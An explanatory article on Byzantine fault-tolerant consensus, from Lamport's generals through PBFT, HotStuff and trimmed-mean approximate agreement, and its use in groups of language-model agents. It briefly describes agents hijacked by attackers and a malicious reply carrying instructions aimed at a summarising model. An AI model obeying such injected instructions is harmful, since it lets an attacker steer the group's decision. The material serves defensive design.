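# Byzantine-robust consensus and its use in collectives of AI agents that answer in natural language

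## What does Byzantine consensus promise?

In distributed computing, Byzantine consensus is the problem of getting a group of computers to agree on one decision by exchanging messages, when some of them may malfunction or send false messages and nobody knows in advance which ones. A consensus protocol specifies what each participant sends, to whom, and when it decides. Flight-control computers, replicated databases and some blockchains run such protocols. More recently, researchers have tried them on groups of language-model agents, which are programs that call a large language model to read messages, make decisions and write replies.

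The guarantees are theorems, so they hold only when their assumptions do. The original theorems are about participants that run fixed code and exchange values that a machine can compare exactly, such as clock readings or yes/no votes.

### From faulty clocks to Byzantine generals

The problem arose at SRI International, a research institute in California, where engineers were building a reliable computer out of several unreliable ones. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) first stated the problem precisely and proved that three processors are too few to tolerate a fault in one of them. In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalls that people had generally assumed three were enough, because the system could follow the majority.

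Processors can synchronise their clocks by exchanging readings and averaging them. A faulty processor can report different times to two neighbours, which then compute different averages even though both are working correctly. Equivocation means sending different messages to different recipients in the same step, and it can happen without malice. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a faulty input unit that puts a marginal voltage on a shared wire, so that some processors read a 0 and others a 1.

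The field also takes its name from a story in the 1982 paper. Several divisions of an army camp around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger, they must all attack or all retreat, and some of them are traitors. In his note on the paper, Lamport says he wanted a story because stories draw attention to problems. He first made the generals Albanian, but changed their nationality after a colleague pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

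Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, order faults by how destructive they are. After a fail-stop fault, or crash, a participant that has behaved correctly until then halts permanently, so it never sends a false message. With an omission fault, it keeps running but loses some of the messages it sends or receives. A Byzantine participant may do anything, including staying silent, equivocating, colluding with others, or behaving correctly for an hour and then lying once.

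The theory does not distinguish Byzantine faults by their cause. A language-model agent counts as Byzantine whether an attacker controls it or it breaks down and emits nonsense. An honest agent is one that follows the protocol, though its answer may still be wrong.

### Agreement, validity and termination

Every participant starts with a value, and the protocol must satisfy three conditions. Agreement requires that no two honest participants decide differently. Validity ties the decision to what honest participants proposed. In the version that Dwork and colleagues use, if all participants start with the same value, they must decide that value. The stronger form of this condition applies even when some participants are faulty. Termination requires that every honest participant eventually decides.

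Any two of these are easy to get. Suppose a few servers must choose between committing a transaction and aborting it.

- If every server always aborts, whatever it started with, they agree and they finish. Validity fails, because they abort even when all of them wanted to commit.
- If every server decides its own starting value at once, validity and termination hold. Agreement fails as soon as two honest servers start with different values.
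- If every server waits until it has received the same value from all the others and holds that value itself, no two honest servers can ever decide differently, and a unanimous proposal is the only one that can win. But one silent server blocks the rest forever, so termination fails.

The difficulty lies in having all three at once while some participants work against it.

Nothing in the list requires the decision to be correct. Lamport and colleagues started with a broader goal, that a few traitors should not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They didn't formalise it because that would mean "saying precisely what a bad plan is". Instead, they used a robust method of combining opinions. If the generals vote between attack and retreat, a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and in that case, they argue, neither plan can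 be called bad. This argument is reasonable for two options but much weaker when the possible answers are essays.

### Why three participants cannot tolerate one traitor

We assume a reliable network in which every message arrives, the receiver always knows who sent it, and a missing message can be detected. Messages are not signed, so a participant can report what someone else said but cannot prove it.

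C holds an order, "attack" or "retreat", that A and B must learn. The honest receivers must end up with the same order, and it must be C's if C is honest. Any consensus protocol would also solve this task, because C could send the order and all three could then run consensus on what they hold. So if this task is impossible, consensus is too. We now compare three possible runs.

| Run | Byzantine participant | What C sends | What the conditions demand |
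|---|---|---|---|
| Attack run | B | "attack" to A and B | A attacks |
| Retreat run | A | "retreat" to A and B | B retreats |
| Split run | C | "attack" to A, "retreat" to B | A and B do the same thing |

In the attack run, B lies by sending exactly the messages that an honest B would send in the retreat run, beginning with "C told me to retreat". In the retreat run, A sends what an honest A would send in the attack run. In the split run, C behaves towards A as it does in the attack run and towards B as it does in the retreat run.

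In the split run, A receives "attack" from C and a report from B that C said "retreat". A receives the same messages in the attack run, where it has to attack. A cannot tell the two runs apart, so it also attacks in the split run. Similarly, B cannot tell the split run from the retreat run, so it retreats. A and B therefore decide differently, although both are honest.

Further rounds of discussion do not help, because the mimicry continues in every round. Pease and colleagues prove the result even for an unlimited number of rounds. Their full proof is useful because the short version with generals is not rigorous. Lamport and colleagues, who give that version, tell the reader to be "very suspicious of such nonrigorous reasoning" because they have seen equally plausible arguments for false results.

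The same proof extends to larger groups. Let n be the number of participants and f the largest number of Byzantine ones that the protocol must tolerate. Suppose a protocol for six participants tolerated two traitors. A, B and C could each run the programs of two of the six. If one of A, B and C were Byzantine, it would control only two of the six, which the protocol tolerates. A, B and C would then have a solution that tolerates one traitor, which is impossible for three participants. The argument works whenever the participants can be divided into three groups of at most f, that is, whenever n is 3f or less. So n must be at least 3f + 1, which means four participants for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three.

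Four participants are enough to tolerate one liar. C sends its order to the other three, each of them repeats what it heard to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three reports it has. If C is honest and one of the others lies, each honest receiver has two true reports and one false one, so the majority is correct. If C is the liar, the other three are honest and have the same three reports, so they reach the same majority, or the same default if there is no majority.

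Approximate agreement also needs more than 3f participants. Lamport and colleagues show this with generals who only have to agree on a time of attack to within ten minutes. If three generals could do that despite a traitor, they could also agree exactly on whether to attack or retreat, which is impossible. They would encode "attack" as one o'clock and "retreat" as two o'clock. A lieutenant who ends up with 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one with 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant whose time falls in between would ask the other lieutenant and copy his decision, or retreat if the other is also undecided.

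### What a signature changes

The proof depends on participants being unable to verify relayed messages. When B tells A "C said retreat", A knows that the message came from B but can't check whether C said it. A digital signature is transferable, so it makes this check possible. C attaches to its order data that only C can produce and anyone can check, and B can pass the signed order on to A.

Signatures rule out the attack run, because B cannot produce a "retreat" order that carries C's signature. In the split run, A and B show each other what they received and find that C signed two contradictory orders. They now know that C is a traitor, and they apply the same rule, such as "retreat when in doubt", to the same pair of orders. Three participants can therefore tolerate one traitor. On a network with reliable timing, signatures let one sender's order spread consistently however many traitors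 there are.

Signatures stop participants from lying about what others said, but not about their own values. This probably explains a small discrepancy in the literature. The 1980 paper allows any number of faults with signatures, while Lamport writes in his note on Pease and colleagues that 2f + 1 processors are enough. Spreading one sender's value needs no honest majority. But if the group then takes a majority vote over everyone's values, honest votes must outnumber false ones, which takes 2f + 1 processors.

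### What the network changes

So far a missing message has counted as evidence of a fault, but this holds only in a synchronous network, where messages arrive within a known time limit and no participant runs more than a known factor slower than another. In an asynchronous network no such limits exist, so participants cannot tell a slow participant from a crashed one. Dwork and colleagues report from earlier work that no deterministic protocol can then guarantee consensus if even one participant crashes. Randomised protocols avoid this limit by giving up any fixed deadline for the decision.

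Real networks usually deliver messages on time, but not always. Dwork and colleagues call a network partially synchronous if message delay has a limit that nobody knows, or if the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment. A protocol for the second kind of network maintains agreement and validity at all times, however badly the network performs, and guarantees termination once the limit takes effect. A protocol that is correct no matter when the limit takes effect can never produce two conflicting decisions, because the limit could take effect just after they were made.

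The table gives the smallest number of participants that can tolerate f faults, from the results that Dwork and colleagues prove or collect.

| Fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | no minimum | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Omission | no minimum | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures | no minimum | 3f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible |

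The third row is surprising because signatures lose their advantage as soon as timing is uncertain. An example with three participants shows why. A wants to attack, B wants to retreat, and the link between them is slow. The traitor C sends A a signed "attack" and B a signed "retreat". A can't rule out that B has crashed, in which case A and C are the only live participants and both want to attack, so A must attack. B retreats for the same reason. By the time A and B can compare signatures, both have decided. Calls to a language model take anywhere from a second to several minutes, so the middle column is usually the realistic one for agents.

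### Who does the counting?

All of these bounds assume that the participants count their votes themselves. Many systems instead use a trusted aggregator, which is a single component that is assumed correct. It collects the answers and applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns many answers into one.

A trusted aggregator can count answers as votes in an ordinary election. Suppose a question has exactly one correct value, every honest participant returns it, and at most f participants return something else. With 2f + 1 answers, the correct value gets at least f + 1 votes and any wrong value gets at most f. With 2f answers, a tie is possible. Three answers are therefore enough to tolerate one bad participant, and five are enough to tolerate two. Without an aggregator, four and seven participants would be needed. Equivocation also no longer helps a bad participant in the vote, because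 the aggregator is the only recipient of its answer.

Lamport and colleagues note that the vote over replicated computers may take place inside the system or outside it, among the users of the output. They add that majority voting relies on healthy processors producing the same output, which they do only if they received the same input. If the input comes from a possibly faulty source, the processors have to agree on it among themselves before a vote on the output can be reliable.

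Designers of replicated services have made use of the difference. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) reviews the usual method, which is to run copies of one program on several machines and feed them the same requests in the same order. In 2003 Yin, Martin and colleagues, in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, split such a service between two groups of machines, one that agrees on the order of the requests and another that carries them out. The first group is still subject to the larger bound, but the second only needs enough machines to outvote its faulty ones. According to their slides, this cuts the number of copies of the service from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1.

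Language-model systems very often have an aggregator called an orchestrator, a program that sends out the question, gathers the replies and picks or merges an answer. If the system's operators trust that program, they need a good voting rule and enough honest voters, but not Byzantine consensus. Consensus is worth using where no such program exists, for instance among agents that belong to different companies, or where the orchestrator itself might fail or be compromised. It can also matter in a system with an orchestrator if agents send one another private messages before they answer, since equivocation is then possible again. An orchestrator that asks another language model to summarise all the replies is hard to trust, because a malicious reply can contain instructions aimed at the summariser.

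### What goes into a language-model agent

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next word fragment. To write a reply, the software draws one fragment according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The text it starts from is called the prompt. For an agent in a group, the prompt typically contains a description of its role, the question, and whatever other agents have written so far. Their messages therefore help shape its next answer.

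Because a language model draws each fragment of text at random, it can give different replies to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how much the replies vary. At zero the software always takes the most probable fragment, though small numerical differences between runs can still change the text. Two honest language-model agents may well differ, whereas healthy copies of a replicated database that receive the same requests in the same order hold identical data afterwards, and a copy that differs is faulty.

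Developers put one question to several agents partly because of this variation. If each agent is right 80 per cent of the time on a yes/no question, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90 per cent of the time and a majority of five about 94 per cent. Agents that share a model and a prompt tend to share mistakes too, so the real gain is smaller. Developers also use several agents so that one hijacked by an attacker cannot settle the outcome alone.

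To count votes, the aggregator must recognise when two answers are the same. "Paris", "The capital is Paris." and "It's Paris, on the Seine" all give the same answer, but a program that compares characters treats them as different. A common remedy is the embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts of similar meaning tend to lie close together. Programs usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This measure captures topic better than truth. "The transfer is safe to approve" and "The transfer is not safe to approve" share their subject and nearly all their words, and embedding models often place such pairs close together even though they contradict each other.

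## How do the classical protocols reach agreement?

The oldest protocols run in rounds and rely on every message arriving before its round ends. Protocols for the internet cannot rely on that, so their participants act as soon as they have heard from enough of the group.

### Oral messages

Lamport and colleagues call a message without a signature an oral message. Their algorithm OM(f) carries a commander's order to the other participants, the lieutenants, when up to f participants are traitors. In OM(0), the commander sends the order, and each lieutenant uses what it receives, or "retreat" if nothing arrives. In OM(1), each lieutenant also repeats what it received to the other lieutenants, then takes the majority value, which lets four participants tolerate one traitor.

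With four participants, this takes nine messages. The table lists all nine for each of two runs, with C as the commander and A, B and D as lieutenants.

| Message | Lieutenant D lies | Commander C lies |
|---|---|---|
| C to A | attack | attack |
| C to B | attack | retreat |
| C to D | attack | attack |
| A to B | attack | attack |
| A to D | attack | attack |
| B to A | attack | retreat |
| B to D | attack | retreat |
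| D to A | retreat | attack |
| D to B | retreat | attack |
| **A decides** | attack (2 to 1) | attack (2 to 1) |
| **B decides** | attack (2 to 1) | attack (2 to 1) |
| **D decides** | (traitor) | attack (2 to 1) |

When D lies, A and B still obey C, but they do not find out who the traitor is. A cannot tell whether D misreported C's order or C really told D to retreat.

One round of repetition is not enough against two traitors. Suppose that in a group of seven, the commander C and the lieutenant D are traitors, and C orders three of the five honest lieutenants to attack and two to retreat. D can then report "attack" to one honest lieutenant, A, and "retreat" to another, B. A counts four votes to two for attacking and attacks, while B counts three against three and follows the default, "retreat". OM(2) prevents this by having each lieutenant act as commander for the order it heard and send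 that order to the others with OM(1).

The proof that this works for any f is by induction. If the commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 traitors remain among the lieutenants, so OM(f − 1) gives all honest lieutenants the same list of reports and therefore the same majority. If the commander is honest, honest lieutenants outnumber traitors at every level of the recursion, so the majority is the commander's order. The algorithm requires many messages. A group of seven with two traitors needs 6 + 30 + 120 = 156, and a group of ten with three traitors needs 3,609.

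The procedure so far distributes only one participant's value. To reach consensus, each participant takes a turn as commander and distributes its own value. The honest participants then hold identical lists of n values and apply the same rule to them, such as a majority vote.

### Signed broadcast

In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (1982, final version 1983), Dolev and Strong used signatures to avoid the explosion in messages. In their protocol, a participant accepts an order in round k only if it carries the signatures of k different participants, starting with the commander's. A participant that accepts a new order adds its own signature and sends the order to everyone else in the next round. After f + 1 rounds, a participant that has accepted exactly one order obeys it, and a participant that has accepted none or several uses a default. Nobody needs to pass on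 more than two orders, because two contradictory orders signed by the commander prove that the commander is faulty.

To see what the last round is for, suppose that two of the four participants, C and D, are traitors, so f is 2 and the protocol runs for three rounds.

- In round 1, C sends a signed "attack" to A and B, and a signed "retreat" to D.
- In round 2, A and B pass on "attack". D adds its signature to "retreat" and sends it to A but not to B.
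- In round 3, A adds its signature to "retreat" and sends it to B.

If the protocol stopped after round 2, A would hold two orders and B only one, so they could decide differently. After round 3, A and B each hold both orders, so both use the default. The traitors cannot repeat D's trick in round 3, because an order that arrives then needs three signatures. With only two traitors, at least one signer must be honest and has already sent the order to everyone.

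No protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds if at least two participants are honest. Dolev and Strong prove this for messages of any kind, even when traitors only fail to pass messages on. They assume that f rounds are enough, then change a run one message at a time so that after each change some honest participant notices no difference and has to decide as before. These changes can turn any run into one in which the commander sends nothing. The decision would then be the same whatever the commander ordered, which contradicts the requirement that lieutenants obey an honest commander.

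In this protocol, signatures stop traitors from inventing orders, and the number of signatures on an order proves how many participants have already handled it. In a group of ten with three traitors, honest participants send at most 180 messages, compared with 3,609 in the oral algorithm. The 1983 version by Dolev and Strong needs only on the order of n × f messages. Signatures also save rounds compared with some protocols that keep communication low without them. Dolev, Fischer and colleagues describe one such protocol in *An efficient algorithm for byzantine agreement without authentication*. It takes 2f + 3 rounds, which is nine for three traitors, while the signed protocol takes four.

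According to the research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019), the signed protocol requires that all participants know one another's public keys beforehand and that the network be synchronous. Synchrony is the harder condition to meet, because every round has to last as long as the slowest message might take.

### Why a protocol without clocks may never finish

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus on an asynchronous network if even one participant may crash. Their model assumes that every message eventually arrives, at most one participant crashes, and no participant sends false messages. Under these conditions, every deterministic protocol that can decide either 0 or 1, but never both in the same run, has a possible run in which no participant ever decides.

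In the proof, a state of the system is open if both decisions are still possible, and settled if only one is. The first step is to show that some starting state is open. Suppose instead that every starting state is settled. Changing the participants' starting values one at a time leads from a state settled on 0 to a state settled on 1, so at some point two states that differ only in one participant's starting value must lead to different decisions. If that participant crashes before it sends anything, the others cannot tell the two states apart and decide the same in both, which is a contradiction.

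The next step shows that an open state can stay open. Specifically, for any message m waiting for a participant p, some order of events ends with the delivery of m and leaves the state open. If no such order existed, delivering m would always settle the outcome. There would then have to be a single event s such that delivering m just before s leads to 0 and delivering it just after s leads to 1.

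- If s happens at another participant, m and s do not affect each other. The system reaches the same state in either order, so the decision cannot depend on the order.
- If s also happens at p, let p fall silent before either event. The others must eventually decide without p, because it might have crashed. But p may only be slow, and its delayed events could still lead to either decision, so the others cannot safely decide.

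Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the claim holds. Applying it repeatedly, to each participant's oldest message in turn, produces a run in which all messages arrive but the decision stays open forever. No participant crashes in this run; having to allow for a crash is enough to make it possible.

The result leaves two ways out, random choices and assumptions about timing, and Fischer and colleagues mention both in their conclusion.

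### Why quorums overlap

Participants must act before they have heard from everyone, because up to f of the n may never answer. Anyone who waits for more than n − f messages may wait forever. Participants therefore wait for a quorum, a set large enough for its joint vote to settle a decision. The protocol must guarantee that two quorums cannot vote for different values.

Suppose each quorum has q members. Two quorums have 2q members in total if shared members are counted twice, but the group has only n participants, so at least 2q − n participants belong to both. Even if all f Byzantine participants are in this overlap, it also contains an honest participant when 2q − n > f, or equivalently q > (n + f)/2. An honest participant votes for only one value in each step, so under this condition two quorums cannot form for different values in the same step.

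With n = 3f + 1, the smallest such quorum has 2f + 1 members. Any two quorums of this size share at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 members, and at least one of these is honest, since at most f are faulty.

| | n = 4, f = 1 | n = 10, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (n + f)/2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Smallest quorum | 3 | 7 |
| Smallest overlap of two quorums | 2 | 4 |
| Honest participants in the overlap | at least 1 | at least 2 |
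| Participants sure to answer (n − f) | 3 | 8 |

The second example shows that a quorum size of 2f + 1 does not always work. With ten participants and f = 2, it gives quorums of five, and two quorums of five may have no participants in common. Two quorums of six would share at least two participants, but if they shared only two, both could be Byzantine.

The quorum must also be small enough to form without the Byzantine participants, so q can be at most n − f. Both conditions can hold only if (n + f)/2 is less than n − f, which means n must be greater than 3f.

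If participants sign their votes, anyone can keep a quorum's signatures on the same exact string as a certificate. A third party that knows the participants' public keys can check the certificate later.

### Reliable broadcast and random coins

Gabriel Bracha used overlapping quorums to prevent equivocation without signatures, on a network with no time limit on message delivery. His reliable broadcast, published in full in 1987, has one sender and works for any n greater than 3f. With n = 3f + 1, it runs as follows.

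1. The sender sends its value to everyone.
2. A participant that receives a value from the sender sends an "echo" of it to everyone. It echoes only one value.
3. A participant that has received 2f + 1 echoes of the same value sends everyone a "ready" message for it. It also does so if it has received f + 1 ready messages for that value, even if it is short of echoes.
4. A participant that has received 2f + 1 ready messages for a value accepts it.

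Suppose a Byzantine sender, C, sends "attack" to two honest recipients, A and B, and "retreat" to a third, D. No recipient can collect three echoes of "retreat", because only C and D would send one. C can echo "attack" to A alone. A then has three echoes and sends a ready message, while B has only two and does not. If C stops there, nobody accepts anything. If C also sends a ready message to B, then B has ready messages from A and C and sends its own. D now has ready messages from A and B and sends one too, and all three recipients accept "attack".

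This holds in general. No two honest participants send ready messages for different values, because any two quorums of echoes share an honest participant, who echoes only one value. And if one honest participant accepts a value, at least f + 1 of the ready messages it received came from honest participants. These messages reach everyone, so every honest participant eventually sends a ready message and accepts the value too. A Byzantine sender can therefore prevent acceptance altogether, but it cannot make honest participants accept different values or make only some of them accept. Reliable broadcast does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because it is allowed to end without a result.

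Full consensus without clocks also requires randomness. Michael Ben-Or published a randomized protocol for this in 1983. With six participants and f = 1, each participant starts a round by sending its current value, 0 or 1, to everyone and waiting for five values, which may include its own. If at least four of them are the same, it proposes that value in a second exchange. Otherwise it sends a blank. It again waits for five messages. It decides on a value if at least four of them propose it, and adopts a value for the next round if at least two do. If fewer than two propose the same value, it flips a coin to choose its next value.

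Any two quorums of four out of six share an honest participant, so honest participants never propose different values in the same round. If one of them decides a value, every other honest participant sees at least two honest proposals for it, adopts it, and decides it in the next round. If nobody decides, coin flips eventually lead to agreement. When all five honest participants flip, they get the same result once in sixteen tries on average. The schedule of delays that keeps a deterministic protocol undecided fails here because nobody knows in advance how the coins will fall.

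Ben-Or's protocol tolerates Byzantine participants only if they make up less than a fifth of the group. Bracha raised the limit to just under a third by sending the protocol's messages through reliable broadcast and having recipients check that each message could follow from earlier ones. Independent coins also make agreement slow in large groups, since the chance that they all match halves with every additional participant. Later protocols use cryptography to give everyone the same unpredictable coin, which makes the expected number of rounds constant, as Yin, Malkhi and colleagues (2018) recount in *HotStuff*.

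### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Deterministic protocols rely on partial synchrony instead. The 1988 protocols by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer were the first to do so, but they required a lot of communication, on the order of n⁴ for one decision according to Yin and colleagues. Castro and Liskov introduced the first practical protocol, usually called PBFT, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999). PBFT keeps several copies of a service, called replicas, consistent while clients send them requests.

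PBFT uses n = 3f + 1 replicas. One is the primary, which proposes the order of the requests, and the others are backups. A view is the period during which one replica is primary. The replicas usually refer to a request by its digest, a short fingerprint computed from the exact text, so changing one comma changes the digest. Each request passes through three phases.

1. **Pre-prepare.** The primary assigns the request the next sequence number and sends this assignment to the backups.
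2. **Prepare.** A backup accepts the assignment unless it has already accepted a different request for the same number in the same view. It then sends a prepare message to all other replicas. A replica that holds the assignment and 2f matching prepare messages has a prepared certificate.
3. **Commit.** A replica with a prepared certificate announces this to the others in a commit message. Once it has 2f + 1 matching commit messages, including its own, it executes the request as soon as it has executed all earlier ones.

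Each replica then sends its result directly to the client. The client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have returned it, because at least one of them is honest.

The prepare phase stops a lying primary from giving one number to two requests. Each request would need a prepared certificate, and the two quorums behind the certificates would share an honest replica that had accepted both, which honest replicas never do. The commit phase is needed because the primary may fail. If replicas executed a request as soon as they had a prepared certificate, one replica might execute request 7 and then lose its connection. If no other replica had completed the certificate, the next primary could give number 7 to a different request. In PBFT, a replica executes the request only after 2f + 1 replicas have reported a certificate, and at least f + 1 of these are honest. Any 2f + 1 replicas that the next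 primary consults must include at least one of those honest replicas.

Backups replace the primary when requests stop being executed. Each backup starts a timer when it is waiting for a request to be executed. If the timer runs out, the backup stops taking part in the current view and sends everyone a signed view-change message containing its prepared certificates. The view number determines the next primary, so the replicas need no election. The new primary collects 2f + 1 view-change messages, including its own. For each sequence number, it again proposes the request with the certificate from the latest view, or an empty request if there is no certificate. It sends the backups the view-change messages as evidence, and they repeat its calculation before accepting the new view.

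A slow network could trigger one replacement of the primary after another, so the replicas double the waiting time after each failed attempt. Byzantine backups cannot force a replacement by themselves, because a replacement requires view-change messages from at least f + 1 replicas. Since the role of primary rotates, at most f primaries in a row can be Byzantine. Timers affect only how quickly the group makes progress. Two honest replicas never execute different requests under the same sequence number, no matter how badly an attacker delays messages.

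Replicas send most of the messages in the prepare and commit phases, when they send to all the others. Not counting the client's request and the replies, one decision among n replicas takes (n − 1) + (n − 1)² + n(n − 1) = 2n(n − 1) messages. That is 24 for four replicas and 19,800 for a hundred.

The slowdown is acceptable for small groups. Castro and Liskov built a replicated file system that ran only 3 per cent slower than a standard system without replication. They measured only normal operation, because their software could not yet replace the primary. In a longer article of 2002, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, they tested groups of four and seven replicas, which ran between 2 per cent faster and 24 per cent slower than unreplicated systems.

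Part of this speed comes from avoiding signatures. On 1999 hardware, a signature took 43 milliseconds to produce, while a message authentication code (a checksum that depends on a key shared by sender and recipient) took about 10 microseconds. But only someone with the shared key can check the code, so the recipient can't use it to prove to a third party who sent the message. In the 1999 version, replicas still sign view-change messages. The 2002 version replaces those signatures too, using additional acknowledgements between replicas.

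HotStuff, which Yin and colleagues designed for blockchains with hundreds of replicas, reduces traffic by having replicas send all votes to the leader. The leader combines 2f + 1 partial signatures into one short threshold signature, which it sends back as the certificate. The number of signatures sent per decision therefore grows in proportion to n instead of n². Replacing the leader also takes much less communication than in PBFT, where it can take on the order of n³ signatures or authentication codes. A new HotStuff leader picks the most recent certificate it has and does not need to forward the other replicas' reports as evidence. Replicas that had committed to an older certificate may switch to the newer one. This requires an additional phase of voting, which delays each decision. Later designs try to reduce the delay. *Fast-HotStuff* (Jalalzai, Niu and colleagues, 2020) returns to two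 rounds, and *HotStuff-1* (Kang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) has replicas send clients an early confirmation after one phase.

### Same input, same output

Participants in PBFT and HotStuff agree on a growing list of requests, which is the state machine approach that Schneider reviewed. On a synchronous network, participants can build such a list from single broadcasts by taking turns as leader. Roughgarden (2021) explains this construction in his lecture notes, using Dolev and Strong's protocol for the broadcasts.

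In all these systems, the replicas agree only on the order of the inputs, and whether they then produce identical outputs depends on the program they run. Castro and Liskov require that all replicas start in the same state and be deterministic, so that the same operation on the same state always gives the same result.

PBFT relies on this requirement in more than one place. Without it, the client might never receive f + 1 matching replies. The replicas also periodically compare digests of their entire state, for example after every hundred requests, and discard old messages only when 2f + 1 digests match. If one of four replicas is Byzantine and stays silent, and an honest one has drifted into a slightly different state, only two digests match where the protocol needs three. The replicas can then no longer clear their logs and eventually stop accepting requests.

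Even ordinary services are partly non-deterministic. For example, a file system records when each file last changed, and replicas that read their own clocks would record different times. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, the primary chooses the time and attaches it to the request, so the replicas agree on both. A faulty primary might choose an absurd time, so the replicas need a deterministic test for rejecting it. If the service needs input from the replicas, the primary instead collects proposals from 2f + 1 of them and attaches them all, and each replica computes the same value from them, such as the median. At most f of the proposals are false, so the median always lies within the range of the honest ones. Replicas that sample text from a language model are also non-deterministic, but free text has no natural order from which to take a median.

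## What if honest participants hold different acceptable values?

Two sensors or two language models can both work properly and still report different values. A protocol can allow honest participants to end up with slightly different results instead of requiring exact agreement, as long as the results are close together and Byzantine participants cannot move them away from what honest participants proposed.

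### Approximate agreement on a number

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986), define this goal for numbers. Agreement now means that the results of any two honest participants differ by at most ε, a tolerance the designer chooses. Validity requires every honest participant's result to lie between the lowest and highest honest starting values. Termination stays the same.

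Their protocol for a synchronous network repeats the same round. Each participant sends its current value to everyone, including itself, then sorts the n values it has received and discards the f lowest and the f highest. From the rest, it picks the lowest value and every f-th value after it (all of them if f is 1). It takes the average of these picks as its new value.

Suppose A, B and C are honest and hold 10, 20 and 40. D is Byzantine and sends 0 to A, 100 to B and 30 to C.

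| Receiver | Values received | After trimming | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10, 20, 40 | 10, 20 | 15 |
| B | 10, 20, 40, 100 | 20, 40 | 30 |
| C | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 20, 30 | 25 |

The honest values now range from 15 to 30, half the original width. C kept D's 30, but this did no harm because 30 lies between two honest values. Any false value that survives the trimming also lies between two honest values. The receiver has discarded f values at or below it, and at most f − 1 of those can be false, so at least one is honest. Likewise, at least one of the f values discarded at or above it is honest, so new values never leave the honest range.

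Dolev and colleagues prove that each round at least halves the range if n is at least 3f + 1. In the example, five rounds bring the range below 1. Larger groups converge faster. With ten participants and one liar, the range shrinks at least eightfold per round.

The protocol also has a version for asynchronous networks, where no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact consensus. Participants wait for only n − f values per round, so two honest participants may hear from different senders and hold lists that differ more. This version needs more than 5f participants. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) reports that a later algorithm needs only 3f + 1.

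Rounding the results does not turn approximate agreement into exact agreement. If two participants hold 14.49 and 14.51, their values are very close but round to 14 and 15, so there is still no single string that both could sign for a certificate.

### When participants hear only their neighbours

In a large network, participants usually exchange messages with only a few others. The mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR) family of algorithms adapts trimming to this case. Each participant discards the most extreme values it receives and moves to a weighted average of the rest and its own value. In the W-MSR version, described in *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), a participant discards the f highest values above its own and the f lowest values below it, or all the values on either side that has fewer than f. Here f is the maximum number of Byzantine neighbours any honest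 participant has.

Trimming can stop the group from agreeing even when nobody lies. For example, six honest participants could form two groups of three, with each participant linked to the other two members of its group and to one partner in the other group. The left group starts at 0 and the right group at 10. With f = 1, each participant on the left hears 0, 0 and 10 and discards the 10. Each participant on the right likewise discards the 0, so all six keep their starting values indefinitely.

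Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, use networks of this kind to show that being well connected is not enough for W-MSR. Splitting the six-member network in two would require removing three participants. That is enough for some other algorithms to tolerate one liar, provided that everyone knows the whole network and the liar sends all its neighbours the same value. W-MSR does not require participants to know the whole network, but it does require the network to have r-robustness, a property LeBlanc and colleagues used to analyse W-MSR in 2013.

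A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of participants, at least one group contains a participant with r or more neighbours outside that group. W-MSR makes all honest values converge if the network is (2f + 1)-robust. The network of six is only 1-robust, because every participant has exactly one neighbour outside its own group of three.

A network of five participants with nine of the ten possible links is 3-robust, so it can tolerate one liar. The smaller of any two separate groups has at most two members, and it always includes someone with at least three neighbours outside the group. A single participant has at least three neighbours. If a pair is not linked, each member has three neighbours outside the pair. If it is linked, at least one member has links to all four other participants, three of whom are outside the pair.

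According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022), some 2f-robust networks fail, so robustness below 2f + 1 does not guarantee success. But a network can succeed without being (2f + 1)-robust. Four participants who are all linked to each other are not 3-robust, because when they are split into two pairs, each has only two neighbours outside its own pair. Trimming still worked for them in the example above.

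*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), which applies trimming to language-model agents, restates an exact condition from earlier work for at most f Byzantine participants in total. Suppose up to f participants are set aside as suspects and the others are divided into left, right and centre parts, of which only the centre may be empty. For every such division, at least one participant on the left or right must hear from at least f + 1 participants in the other two parts. The group of four meets this condition, but the two groups of three do not.

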